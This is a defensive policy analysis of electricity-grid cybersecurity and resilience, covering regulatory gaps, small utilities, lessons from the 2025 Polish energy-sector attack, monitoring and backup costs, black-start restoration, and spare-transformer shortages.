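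The *Roadmap* also identifies a gap in the current communications standard, which protects data travelling between control centres but not on the links from control centres to power stations and substations. Many of these links run over telecommunications companies' networks, which utilities do not control and which state-backed hackers have already entered.

However, NERC says it often lacked objective data on how consistently companies apply security measures and how well they respond to incidents. It relied instead on expert judgement and an industry survey, and it advises readers to treat its scores only as rough indications of high, medium or low risk. Outsiders should be cautious about any single percentage, since even NERC, which writes the standards, often cannot measure how well companies carry them out.

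The security company Dragos says that only 46 per cent of the sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring. The figure is plausible, given that the American monitoring rules do not begin to apply until 2028, but Dragos sells monitoring, and sites that ask for an assessment may not be typical. The figure also combines electricity companies with other industries.

A national count of industrial equipment reachable from the internet is a poor measure of the grid's exposure, because a scan can find a controller without showing who owns it or what it runs. The hacking group CyberAv3ngers has still found enough exposed equipment for several years of attacks.

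The rules allow some delay in installing security fixes. At high- and medium-impact sites, American companies must check for new fixes at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the relevant ones or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. Low-impact sites have no equivalent deadline.

Regulators also differ in how often they punish companies. In 2019 NERC fined one American company $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. In Britain, a speaker in the committee debate published as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 10* said a review had found no confirmed major penalties under the 2018 regulations between 2021 and 2024, and doubted that regulators had the resources to oversee the many more companies the bill would cover. The lack of major penalties could mean that companies complied or that regulators preferred to work with them informally, but it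 gives companies that are reluctant to comply little reason to fear punishment.

### Why are small utilities and independent sites often weaker?

Security has high fixed costs, so a specialist costs a small utility more per customer. To use invented numbers, a salary of $150,000 a year is 15 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers and $15 for one with 10,000. The small utility may give the job to someone who also looks after the office computers, and nobody may be watching the network at night. The risk is that intruders go unnoticed, as Volt Typhoon did for a long time at the utility in Littleton.

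Independent wind, solar and battery sites often belong to investment companies that hire other firms to run them. A site may have no staff of its own. One firm may maintain the equipment, another monitor output and a third sell the electricity, and each needs remote access. If the contracts don't say who must change passwords or install security fixes, each firm may assume that another is doing it.

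NERC found that a large share of American generation, and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access. Some of that access belongs to outside firms that provide control, maintenance or monitoring but do not have to register with NERC. NERC's standards require multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems but only suggest it for low-impact ones. NERC says it is often missing where an outside firm manages the connection. In July 2026, requiring it for low-impact systems was still a recommendation, according to Texas RE (2026), which oversees the standards in Texas.

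Remote maintenance saves money and can shorten ordinary breakdowns, but an intruder who gets into the maintenance firm's network might reach all of its customers at once. Sites with similar equipment can also be attacked together even if they share no network, as happened in Denmark and Poland. The owners may never have dealt with each other, so they might not know that their sites could fail together.

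Even a well-run company can lose track of what its suppliers do. FERC's auditors warned companies to check the work of outside firms they hire to carry out their duties under the standards, because the companies remain responsible for those duties. A small utility may not have anyone qualified to check.

These sites are also becoming more important. NERC says that sites with the strictest mandatory protections make up a smaller share of the grid than they did a decade ago, and that the share is still shrinking. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that a growing portion of operational technology "plays a critical role in grid operations" but lies outside the high and medium tiers. NERC has begun registering smaller wind, solar and battery sites, which at least lets it identify them.

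### Shared warnings and federal money

A small utility might never discover an intrusion without a warning from another company. SektorCERT monitored many Danish energy companies, so it could see that a single campaign was hitting them. A tip-off also helped Ukraine stop the April 2022 attack. In North America, E-ISAC is responsible for sharing such warnings. Its parent, NERC, gets most of its money from fees on electricity users, so E-ISAC depends less on the federal budget than similar centres in other sectors.

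Sharing information about attacks still has legal and practical limits. A victim may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, and a government may want to keep its knowledge of an attacker secret. A US law from 2015 protects companies from some of the legal risk, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. Warnings can also arrive late. The public account of the attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant did, though CERT Polska may have warned operators privately sooner.

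Federal help shrank during the same period. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, roughly 1,000 people. At the end of September, it stopped funding a centre that shares threat information with state and local governments, including some that own electricity utilities. The centre now charges for membership. A federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity offered about $92 million in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about $280 million the year before.

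Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys told Sabin that recent cuts and uncertainty about grants leave communities "more vulnerable to future cyberattacks". That is likely true of towns that relied on free federal services, although nobody has publicly tied an intrusion to the cuts, and Qualys sells products that could replace some of the lost help. CISA has also kept issuing warnings, including the one about AI-generated scripts in August 2026. The cuts probably affect labor-intensive work, such as testing a small utility's network or helping it recover, more than they affect writing advisories.

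### Does compliance make a grid safer?

The strongest evidence that mandatory standards work is the uneven use of multi-factor authentication. NERC reports that companies use it for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems, where it is required, but that many connections to smaller sites lack it. It also says that companies may apply basic protections inconsistently where no rule requires them. Large sites tend to have more money and staff, so they might have adopted these measures anyway. But that probably doesn't explain all of the difference when one company runs sites at more than one impact level.

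No confirmed cyberattack has cut off power to American customers, so outage counts can't show whether companies that comply with security rules are better protected than those that don't.

Critics of the standards can point to the paperwork they require. FERC estimates that keeping records for all the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours a year and costs about $64.4 million, according to PolicyRisk (2026). For the 1,492 companies in that estimate, this averages about $43,000 and 560 hours each, or a little over a quarter of a full-time job. Nearly half the hours go to the standard that contains the low-impact rules. The average would be a small burden for a large utility, but at a small one the hours may come from the only person who understands the control system.

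FERC expects each of the 406 small companies affected by the new low-impact rules to spend about $19,000 on implementing them and another $14,938 on records over three years, which makes records 44 per cent of the cost. FERC does not consider the total significant for these companies, and $34,000 is cheap if it prevents even one intrusion. But the companies might get more security for the same money if they spent less of it on proving what they did.

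Some documentation improves security. A company needs an accurate list of its equipment to know which security fixes apply, and it needs written procedures in case the engineer who knows the system is away during an attack. Other records exist mainly for auditors. FERC's figures do not separate the two kinds, so they give an upper limit on the effort that record-keeping diverts from security.

NERC warns against adding new requirements "indiscriminately" and wants to focus on a few measures that each reduce many risks. According to FERC's summary, one of its March 2026 rules reduced the administrative work for companies that cannot meet a requirement in the usual way and protect their systems by other means instead.

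A more ambitious proposal would replace many detailed requirements with security objectives and let each company decide how to meet them. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that companies would identify systems by what they do and how much they affect the grid, and would include outside services such as cloud computing as well as equipment. This could close some of the gaps that suppliers create, and companies could adopt new defences without waiting for NERC to rewrite a standard. But auditors would have to judge whether a company's approach was good enough, and two auditors might disagree. A small utility without a security specialist might also find a fixed checklist easier to follow.

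## What can a utility achieve?

A utility cannot count on keeping every intruder out, but it can close the easiest ways in at modest cost. It can also prepare so that an outage caused by an intrusion is more likely to last hours than days. Much of this work is voluntary, because the rules impose few requirements on many small sites. Some of the best evidence comes from Poland, where one group attacked many similar sites on the same day in December 2025 and some of the defences worked.

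### What held in Poland?

At the large heat and power plant, antivirus software did not recognise the attackers' wiper. Endpoint protection, which watches what programs do on each computer, stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day and failed again, according to CERT Polska. They also overwrote data on a server's disks by another method, so the software reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it.

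At some wind and solar farms, the computers that staff use to view and operate the equipment still had the password set at installation. The attackers knew it and damaged the data on those machines. Where the password was different, they failed to break in and the computer was undamaged.

At the smaller heat and power plant, staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the attack started. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they reset the affected controllers and reloaded the programs from stored copies, which shortened the outage.

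These cases are more informative than most because the attackers and the date were the same and much of the equipment was similar. Investigators could also see how two of the defences worked, because the records contain the failed password guesses and the moment when the endpoint software stopped the wiper.

They are still not an experiment, because nobody assigned the better passwords at random, and an owner who changes a password may also be careful in other ways. The attackers may have had little time for each site and moved on when one was hard to get into. The evidence about the staff is the weakest, because there was no similar plant with slower staff for comparison. The turbine outage might have been fairly short even with slower staff, since the attackers stopped the turbine but are not known to have broken it.

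Changing a default password removes an easy way in, but attackers can still use others. The installers of one communications device had replaced its default password, but the attackers logged in anyway, and CERT Polska could not determine how.

### Ten investments compared

The table uses short names for the four planning scenarios: many small sites, one utility, regional blackout and war. Most entries in the cost column list a resource instead of a price, because the price depends heavily on the number and age of a utility's sites.

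| Investment | Main cost | Where it helps most | If attackers become faster and more numerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking equipment off the internet | Staff time to find it, and a safer connection for contractors | Many small sites, one utility | Still works |
| Strong login checks | Part of a package costing a small American company about $19,000 | Many small sites, one utility | Still works unless attackers bypass the login |
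| Replacing default passwords | Hours or days of staff time | Many small sites | Still works if each site has its own password |
| Separating networks | Equipment, design work and sometimes a planned outage | One utility, regional blackout | Slows attackers, but fails if they control the device that separates the networks |
| Monitoring | Software, and about five people for one round-the-clock post | One utility, regional blackout | Weaker unless some responses are automatic |
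| Engineering limits | Little in a new plant, more in an old one | Regional blackout, war | Still works |
| Disconnecting control networks | Extra staff on site while links are down | Many small sites, one utility | Works only if staff can decide quickly |
| Manual operation | Crews and regular practice | One utility, war | Still works, but crews can run out |
| Offline backups and spare controllers | Storage, stock and staff time to keep copies current | All four | Still works until the spares run out |
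| Rehearsal | Staff days | All four | Still works |

### Prevention

The obvious first step for a utility is to take its controllers off the internet. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted internet-facing controllers at water facilities in several states, which affected the facilities' operations. An attacker who scans the internet with AI will find an exposed controller sooner than one working without it, but will not find a controller that isn't connected. This protection therefore remains effective as the number of attackers grows.

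The work begins with an inventory, because owners often don't know what they have exposed. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that unknown exposure is a particular risk where an outside firm has remote access. If the utility closes that access, it has to give the firm another way in or pay it to send someone.

A private network is not enough protection on its own. Attackers got into the smaller Polish plant through one that wrongly allowed devices at different sites to contact each other. CERT Polska recommends blocking such contact and trusting a private network no more than the internet if the utility does not control it.

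Stronger login checks would have removed another weakness in Poland, where the farms' remote-access equipment accepted a password alone. CERT Polska says reusing accounts and passwords across sites is common in the industry, so one stolen password may give an attacker access to many sites. The best public cost figure is FERC's estimate of $19,000 for small companies, but that estimate covers detecting malicious traffic as well as securing logins.

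Replacing default passwords takes less work. In a hypothetical utility with 40 devices, at 15 minutes each, it would take ten hours plus travel, though old equipment can take much longer. Crews will need the new passwords during an emergency, when the computer that stores them may be down, so the utility should keep an offline copy in a locked place.

Separating networks had mixed results in Poland. Many of the farms had divided their networks into sections, but a single device at each farm controlled the traffic between sections, and the attackers had taken over that device. Polish distribution companies usually require farms to communicate with them over a simple data link, which CERT Polska says makes an intruder at a farm less likely to reach the company's own network. A utility gets more from separation if the barrier does not depend on one set of passwords. A one-way gateway is stronger,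 but it does not work where operators need to send instructions as well as receive measurements.

### Can faster patching keep up?

AI developers have put much of their effort into finding software flaws, but utilities are short of the people and time to install the fixes. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave vetted organisations its most capable models to search for flaws. The organisations found many, but Anthropic (2026) says the project has not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It found that flaws had become easier to discover but were still difficult to check and fix.

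Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association says that fixes must come as quickly as AI finds flaws (S&P Global, 2026). That is reasonable to ask of software companies, but utilities have to test updates away from live equipment before installing them, as the five agencies advise. A small utility may have no second controller to test them on, which is one reason to buy a spare.

Patching would also have left much of the Polish problem unsolved. CERT Polska found that some of the remote-access devices had gone without security fixes for long periods, and it could not rule out that the attackers had exploited a flaw. But default passwords enabled much of the damage inside the farms, and installing updates does not necessarily change a password. Utilities should patch the devices nearest to outside networks first, as the agencies advise, and put other barriers in front of equipment they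 can update only once a year or not at all.

### Limitation

Monitoring gives a utility early warning of an attack, but this helps only if someone acts on it. The large Polish plant's software detected a probable attempt to steal login details months before the wiper attack. At the smaller plant, investigators later found traces of the intruder from 18 December, 11 days before the turbine stopped. Some of the intruder's activity was on a Sunday and on Christmas Day, when few plants have a security specialist at work.

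A round-the-clock watch is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. At an assumed $150,000 a person, that is $750,000 a year. A utility with 10,000 customers would have to charge each of them $75 a year. If 50 such utilities shared the post, each would pay $15,000 a year, though the one analyst on duty could not handle attacks on several of them at once.

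Faster attackers make it harder for people to respond in time. Booz Allen's AI agents needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin as saying that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. The wiper at the large Polish plant failed because software blocked it without waiting for a person. Utilities can safely automate this kind of blocking on most office computers. On a controller, a mistaken block could itself stop a turbine, so a person usually has to decide whether to block.

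The agencies suggest comparing changes in control systems with the utility's work orders. If a controller's settings change and nobody had planned any work, staff should find out why. A small utility can make this check without an AI expert, but it has to keep accurate work orders.

Disconnecting the control network from everything else can keep out an intruder who has not yet reached it and cut off one who is operating it remotely. Several Danish companies did this in 2023. Staff lose some remote views and controls, however, and may have to travel to sites they normally run from a desk. Utilities should decide beforehand who can order the disconnection outside office hours, and find out which functions would stop. They can also keep contractors' connections switched off except during planned work, so that protection does not depend on a quick decision.

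Engineering limits are physical or hard-wired protections that keep a machine within safe bounds whatever commands its software sends. They work even when nobody has noticed the intruder. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, however capable the attacker's AI model is, and a mechanical trip stops a turbine that spins too fast. Some controllers have a physical switch that prevents changes to their program until someone at the site turns it.

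Protections that keep equipment within safe limits are most valuable against lasting damage, which could turn an outage of hours into one of weeks. They do little against an attacker who only wants to switch something off, because a stopped turbine is within its safe limits. Many modern protective relays run on software, and the attackers in the Polish incident disabled two of them, so a utility should check which of its protections are independent of the network.

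Such limits are easiest to add while a plant is being designed. In an old plant, engineers have to work out which failures would be worst, install the protection and test it, probably during a shutdown. Limits that disconnect generators can also make a blackout worse, as they did in Spain, so utilities have to agree on some settings with the grid operator.

### Restoration

The smaller Polish plant recovered quickly because its staff had copies of the controllers' programs. Without them, engineers might have had to rewrite the programs from old documents. Such copies have to be kept offline, since an intruder with administrative access can delete a backup as easily as the original. They also have to be current and tested. A copy from before the last upgrade could restart a machine with the wrong settings.

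Better preparation could have eased two problems with the plant's recovery. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, but the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have attacked the restored controllers again. Cutting the outside connections first would have reduced that risk. Resetting the controllers also erased their records, which made the investigation harder. With spares, staff could have installed clean controllers and kept the originals for the investigators.

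Spares run out if many sites fail together. A company with 30 similar wind farms and two spare controllers could repair two farms immediately, but would then compete with other owners for new controllers. Neighbouring utilities with the same equipment could share a larger store of spares, although they might all need it on the same day. Old models are harder to replace because the manufacturer may no longer make them.

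Operators in Ukraine restored power manually, but crews lose that skill as grids are automated. Engineers who used to switch substations by hand are retiring, and their successors may have done it only in a classroom. Few organisations in the SANS survey said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond two days. Utilities can preserve the skill by having crews run a substation by hand during planned maintenance, when they are already on site. Manual operation also requires paper diagrams, working radios and equipment that still has local controls.

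An attacker who hits more sites can leave a utility short of crews, even though a more skilled attacker does not make a hand-operated switch harder to close. Suppose one crew needs an hour to restore each substation, including the drive. Ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, but three crews need ten hours. If the attackers disconnect 90 substations, ten crews need nine hours and three crews need 30. Manual work is also too slow for the fastest failures, so a utility needs automatic protection for the first seconds and crews for the hours that follow.

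A utility can find out whether any of this works by rehearsing it. Maintenance was under way at the smaller Polish plant on the day of the attack, so the company first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. An exercise should therefore begin with an unexplained fault, as a real attack might. Staff would have to decide when to call for help, disconnect the network and load a backup. If a dozen people spend two days a year on this, it takes 24 working days, which is a lot for a small utility but less than one month of a round-the-clock watch.

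### What should a small utility pay for first?

A rough calculation helps to set the order. At $10 per kilowatt-hour, a 24-hour outage for all 10,000 customers of a small utility would cost $2.88 million, a tenth of the loss in the earlier example with 100,000 customers. If an attack caused such an outage once in 50 years, the loss would average $57,600 a year.

On these assumptions, a $750,000 watch would cost 13 times the losses it could prevent. A shared watch at $15,000 would pay for itself if it prevented about a quarter of those losses. Backups, spares and practice that halved the length of the outage would be worth $28,800 a year, and some of that preparation would also help after storms. All these benefits would fall by almost 90% if they were calculated using the much lower value that Texan households put on their supply.

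The calculation depends on a guess about how often attacks happen and leaves out deaths and unsafe water, but it still supports a clear order of work for most small utilities. They should start with exposed equipment, passwords, login checks and offline backups, then practise manual operation and buy a few spares. They should share monitoring with others. A large utility can afford its own monitoring and has more equipment whose loss would affect a whole region, so it should adopt engineering limits and constant monitoring sooner.

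### Who is helping small utilities?

Governments and companies announced a series of programmes in 2026 to help utilities with the cost.

| Programme | Help offered | Open to electricity utilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (White House, July) | Warnings about flaws and how to fix them | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Accelerator Program (American Public Power Association) | Security assessments | Yes, public ones |
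| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas, August) | Assessments and help with repairs | No, water only |
| Daybreak for America (OpenAI, September) | Access to AI models | Yes |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic, October) | AI models and engineers for security companies | Indirectly |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos and SANS, October) | Monitoring equipment, installation and training | Yes, with annual revenue under $100 million |

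None of the announcements includes a measured effect on intrusions or outages, which is unsurprising for programmes only months old. Watershed 250, a six-month pilot, began on 31 August and should run until about the end of February 2027. Its lessons will inform any expansion to other states, and the White House has been developing similar efforts for other sectors, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).

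OpenAI has committed $1 billion worldwide in subsidised access, training and technical support, including a pilot to train state and local defenders to use its models. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems. A model can help a utility review old software or sort through alerts, but someone still has to know how restarting a particular controller affects the town's supply.

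Anthropic's programme works through companies that already protect infrastructure, including Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. This should bring in some of the missing engineering knowledge. However, Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear who will pay for the computing, or how the companies will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities.

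The Accenture, Dragos and SANS foundation comes closest to what a small electricity utility needs, because it pays for installation as well as software. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) promise about $10 million in funding and services for up to 500 utilities, or roughly $20,000 each. More than 50,000 organisations fall below the revenue limit, so the first phase can reach at most 1 per cent of them. Helping all of them at the same rate would cost about $1 billion.

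Free software has spread slowly before. Dragos began offering its monitoring platform free to small utilities in December 2023, and by October 2026 a little over 100 had access. At that rate, about three a month, reaching 500 would take about 14 years from the launch. The foundation could move faster if installation was what slowed Dragos down. The sponsors also have a commercial interest, since a utility that gets used to a free product may later pay for it. CyberScoop reported that Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority of Dragos for $3.25 billion.

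Utilities lost some existing help while these programmes were starting. Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026) reported in September that CISA had ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition, blamed "severe budget cuts". The new programmes may replace some of that work, but a utility must now find out which ones it qualifies for and apply. That task often falls to the same one or two people who run its computers.

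Water utilities have also turned to volunteers and charities. In November, a new group was giving free cybersecurity help to water utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). DEF CON Franklin is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems, but its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Small electricity utilities will probably need federal help too, because a grant can pay for a year of monitoring but they will need it every year.

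## What can national governments and grid operators achieve?

Governments and grid operators handle the jobs that no single utility can, such as restarting a national grid, keeping spare transformers for a whole region and sanctioning a foreign military unit. Several of these jobs take years. A large transformer ordered in December 2026 would probably arrive in 2029, so most of the spares available before then are ones that utilities already own or have on order.

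The table uses the short names for the four planning scenarios. The times for communications, common designs, reserves and cross-border lines are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to put in place | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Black-start tests and joint training | Months to begin, then every three years | Regional blackout, war |
| Practice at restarting under cyberattack | Months to plan, about a week to run | Regional blackout, war |
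| Backup communications | One to two years | One utility, regional blackout, war |
| Sharing existing spare transformers | Months to agree, then 30–60 days to install one | Regional blackout, war |
| Buying new spare transformers | Two to four years | Regional blackout, war |
| Common transformer designs | A decade or more to spread through a grid | Regional blackout, war |
| Larger operating reserves | Days with existing plants, a year or more with new batteries | Many small sites |
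| Links to neighbouring grids | Up to a decade for a new line | Many small sites, regional blackout, war |
| Sanctions and criminal charges | Often years after the attack | No measurable effect in any |
| Disrupting attackers' infrastructure | Months of investigation | Many small sites, one utility |

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start therefore begins at stations that can start from a battery or a small diesel generator, many of them hydroelectric. Operators use one of these to energise a line to a larger station, which can then start. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because a large block would pull down the frequency of such a small grid. But they also need enough load, because lines that carry too little power push up the voltage.

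Operators build several of these small grids, or islands, then synchronise and connect them. If a neighbouring grid still has power, they can also restore power from the border inwards, which is usually easier because the neighbour's generators hold the frequency steady.

Spain and Portugal used both methods after the blackout of 28 April 2025, which was not caused by an attack. The European expert panel blamed failures of voltage control. In June 2025 the Spanish minister Sara Aagesen said that the country's largest ever cybersecurity investigation had found no evidence of an attack, according to La Moncloa (2025), the Spanish government's press office. Investigators did find security weaknesses.

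| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:43 | The first Spanish substation has power again, through a line from France |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| About 17:00 | Parts of ten Spanish regions have supply |
| 18:36 | Portugal reconnects to the European grid through Spain |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission network is fully back |
| 04:00 | Every substation on Spain's transmission network has power |
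| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |

Most of the Spanish times come from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), and the count of islands comes from Power Peak Digest. Published durations differ slightly because a substation can be live while some of the customers it supplies are still without power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives up to 16 hours for parts of Spain, while *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

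Conditions for a restart were good because nobody had attacked the equipment, operators could trust their control systems, and France and Morocco still had power. Even so, black-start attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start. Small solar installations that operators could neither see nor control destabilised the islands, which is one reason to reconnect such installations last. ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, says Spain did this.

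The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and joint training at least as often for grid operators, distribution companies and power stations. Its recommendations are voluntary unless national regulators make them binding. Regulators probably should, because a test costs little compared with a regional blackout, and the Spanish failures show that a station listed as able to start alone can fail to do so when needed.

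### Backup communications

The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and generators failed, according to Power Magazine. The panel therefore recommended voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours and don't depend on the public telephone network.

Twenty-four hours of backup power would have been more than enough for the Iberian blackout, but not for the Lloyd's scenario, in which parts of New York City lose power for two weeks. Operators planning for a regional blackout therefore need a way to refuel or recharge the equipment. The backup communication links should also be separate from the control network, because a radio system that an intruder can reach with the same passwords would help in a storm but not in a cyberattack.

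### Restarting while the attacker is still there

No confirmed cyberattack has forced operators to carry out a black start, so the best evidence comes from exercises. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran seven exercises between 2017 and 2020 to test tools for restarting a grid under attack. The programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

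DARPA built small working substations on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island, and connected them with power lines. The lines were live at 13,200 volts, E&E News reported. Volunteers from real utilities had to carry power from one substation to the next until it reached a critical building, while a team of hackers kept attacking. The November 2018 exercise lasted seven days and simulated an outage that had already gone on for weeks, according to Defense One (2018). CyberScoop describes two mock utilities that had to synchronise their systems under renewed attack. By the last exercise, in October 2020, there were three mock utilities.

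DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) explains that restarting a grid after a cyberattack differs from restarting it after a storm because attackers can falsify what operators see. If a screen shows that a dead substation has power, nobody will try to restore it, and the whole area it supplies stays dark. The researchers therefore built sensors that measure the state of the grid without relying on the compromised control system. They also built a separate emergency network so that responders could talk without the attackers listening or interfering.

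In the last exercise, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves, which is better evidence of practical value than a demonstration by the developers. DARPA says the tools caught threats but does not compare restoration times with and without them. The exercise's three mock utilities on an island also differ greatly from a grid with thousands of substations, some of which may have no spare staff to send.

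Two gaps remained when the programme ended. Most grid devices had no built-in way for investigators to see what an intruder had done, and removing a device for examination is difficult while the grid needs it. Operators who lose their control systems may also have to spend weeks building a computer model of the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that cut the modelling time from several days to minutes or seconds.

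The Department of Energy has since turned the exercise into Liberty Eclipse, a regular training programme for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The original seven exercises took place before AI agents could attack a network by themselves. Newer ones should include such an agent, because it would leave operators less time between clearing a device and the next attempt to break into it.

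### Spare transformers

Spare transformers help grid operators restore power after missiles, gunfire or storms destroy large transformers. They could also help after a cyberattack that caused physical damage, as the 2016 attackers in Ukraine apparently intended. They would not have shortened any of the three confirmed cyber-caused blackouts, because none of those attacks destroyed a large transformer.

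The average wait for a new transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that by mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid. pv magazine (2026) cites waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

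A US government study put the factory price of a large transformer at $2–7.5 million in 2010, before transport and installation. Prices have risen 77 per cent since 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie's figures in Power Magazine.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told the magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the initial drawings. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and a buyer would count the wait from an earlier date. He also complained that utilities only consider familiar suppliers. That is easy to check, and a regulator could ask utilities to invite more bids.

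Demand will probably keep the queue for transformers long. A Johns Hopkins University study found that the United States could be almost 15 per cent short of transformers by 2030 if electricity demand stays high, and about 25 per cent short if a trade dispute also cut off materials. If demand grew only modestly, supply would meet it. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). By adding to demand, AI makes it harder to stock spares, whether or not it is used to attack grids.

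### Why is it hard to share spares?

A utility with a suitable spare can recover much faster. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, a guideline from the largest US grid operator, sets a target of replacing a transformer in 30–60 days. The target excludes time to repair damaged foundations and delays from closed roads or bridges, which matter because the largest transformers weigh about 400 tons.

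Smaller utilities often can't afford their own spares. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in *Electricity Grid* (2023) that purchase and transport costs keep some from holding them. It wanted the Department of Energy to plan how to support the industry's sharing schemes.

Utilities need fewer spare transformers if they share them. Suppose 20 utilities each have one transformer of the same design, with a 5 per cent chance of failing in the two and a half years it takes to get a new one. If the failures are independent, three shared spares, rather than 20, would be enough about 98 per cent of the time. But an attack can damage several transformers on the same day, so the failures would not be independent, and a pool sized for accidents could run out at once.

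The best-known American scheme for sharing spares obliges members to sell them to each other if a terrorist attack disables a substation and the president declares an emergency. But investigators can take months to find out how an attack happened, as they did at the smaller Polish heat and power plant, and members may argue in the meantime about whether they have to sell. It would be better to tie the obligation to the damage, whatever the cause.

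A bigger obstacle is that few transformers share a design. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation by a US Energy Department official (Pereira, 2026). Distribution transformers, which are smaller, come in more than 80,000 configurations. In December 2024, the department chose nine projects to develop more adaptable transformers, but it was still negotiating the awards 16 months later. Manufacturers and utilities are also working on common specifications for distribution transformers, and a few volunteers are trying them out.

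A spare has to fit the foundations and lines, so common designs need to standardise voltages, dimensions and connections, but not passwords or control software. Keeping passwords separate and control software varied would mostly avoid the problem seen in Denmark and Poland, where attackers could enter many sites because the equipment was so similar.

### What should governments buy?

In *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, proposed a "virtual" transformer reserve, with the government as buyer of last resort. Manufacturers could then build more without fearing that orders would fall. The council rejected a government warehouse full of transformers. That makes sense when so few designs match, since many of the stored units would fit only a handful of sites. But factory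 capacity can't replace a destroyed transformer within a month, so a government worried about war also needs some physical spares for the designs that serve the most people.

In October 2026 the US government offered more than $230 million to expand domestic manufacturing, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (2026). At an assumed $10 million each, that money would buy 23 large transformers. New factories would help for longer, but are unlikely to do so before the end of the decade. Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, expected to be the country's largest for these transformers, is due in 2028.

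Another policy could slow the supply of grid equipment. In August 2026, President Trump declared an emergency and moved to block some foreign-made equipment (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Industry groups supported the aim but argued that the rules should depend on what equipment can do, not where it was made (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*).

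Their argument is strong for transformers. The tank of copper, steel and oil offers a hacker little to attack, but a remotely controlled monitoring unit attached to it might give a foreign supplier access. Blocking only the monitoring unit improves security and avoids a wait for another transformer that could last years.

### Ukraine's repairs

Ukraine has had more practice than any other country at repairing a grid under attack. Its crews can often restore some supply within hours or days by routing power around a damaged substation. Replacing a destroyed transformer is harder because a compatible spare has to be available.

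Much of Ukraine's transmission network runs at 330,000 or 750,000 volts, voltages inherited from the Soviet Union, while most of the European Union uses 400,000 and 220,000. Lithuania also has a 330,000-volt network, so it could donate large transformers that matched. Many richer countries had none to offer at that voltage and sent generators, cables and smaller equipment. Planners elsewhere could find out now, at almost no cost, which foreign transformers would fit their own grids.

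Large donated equipment takes a long time to move, even when it is compatible with the recipient's grid. Lithuania also gave Ukraine a whole disused power station, which took about 11 months to dismantle and deliver. An international fund for energy repairs has raised more than €1 billion, but new transformers bought with that money are subject to the same wait as everyone else's orders.

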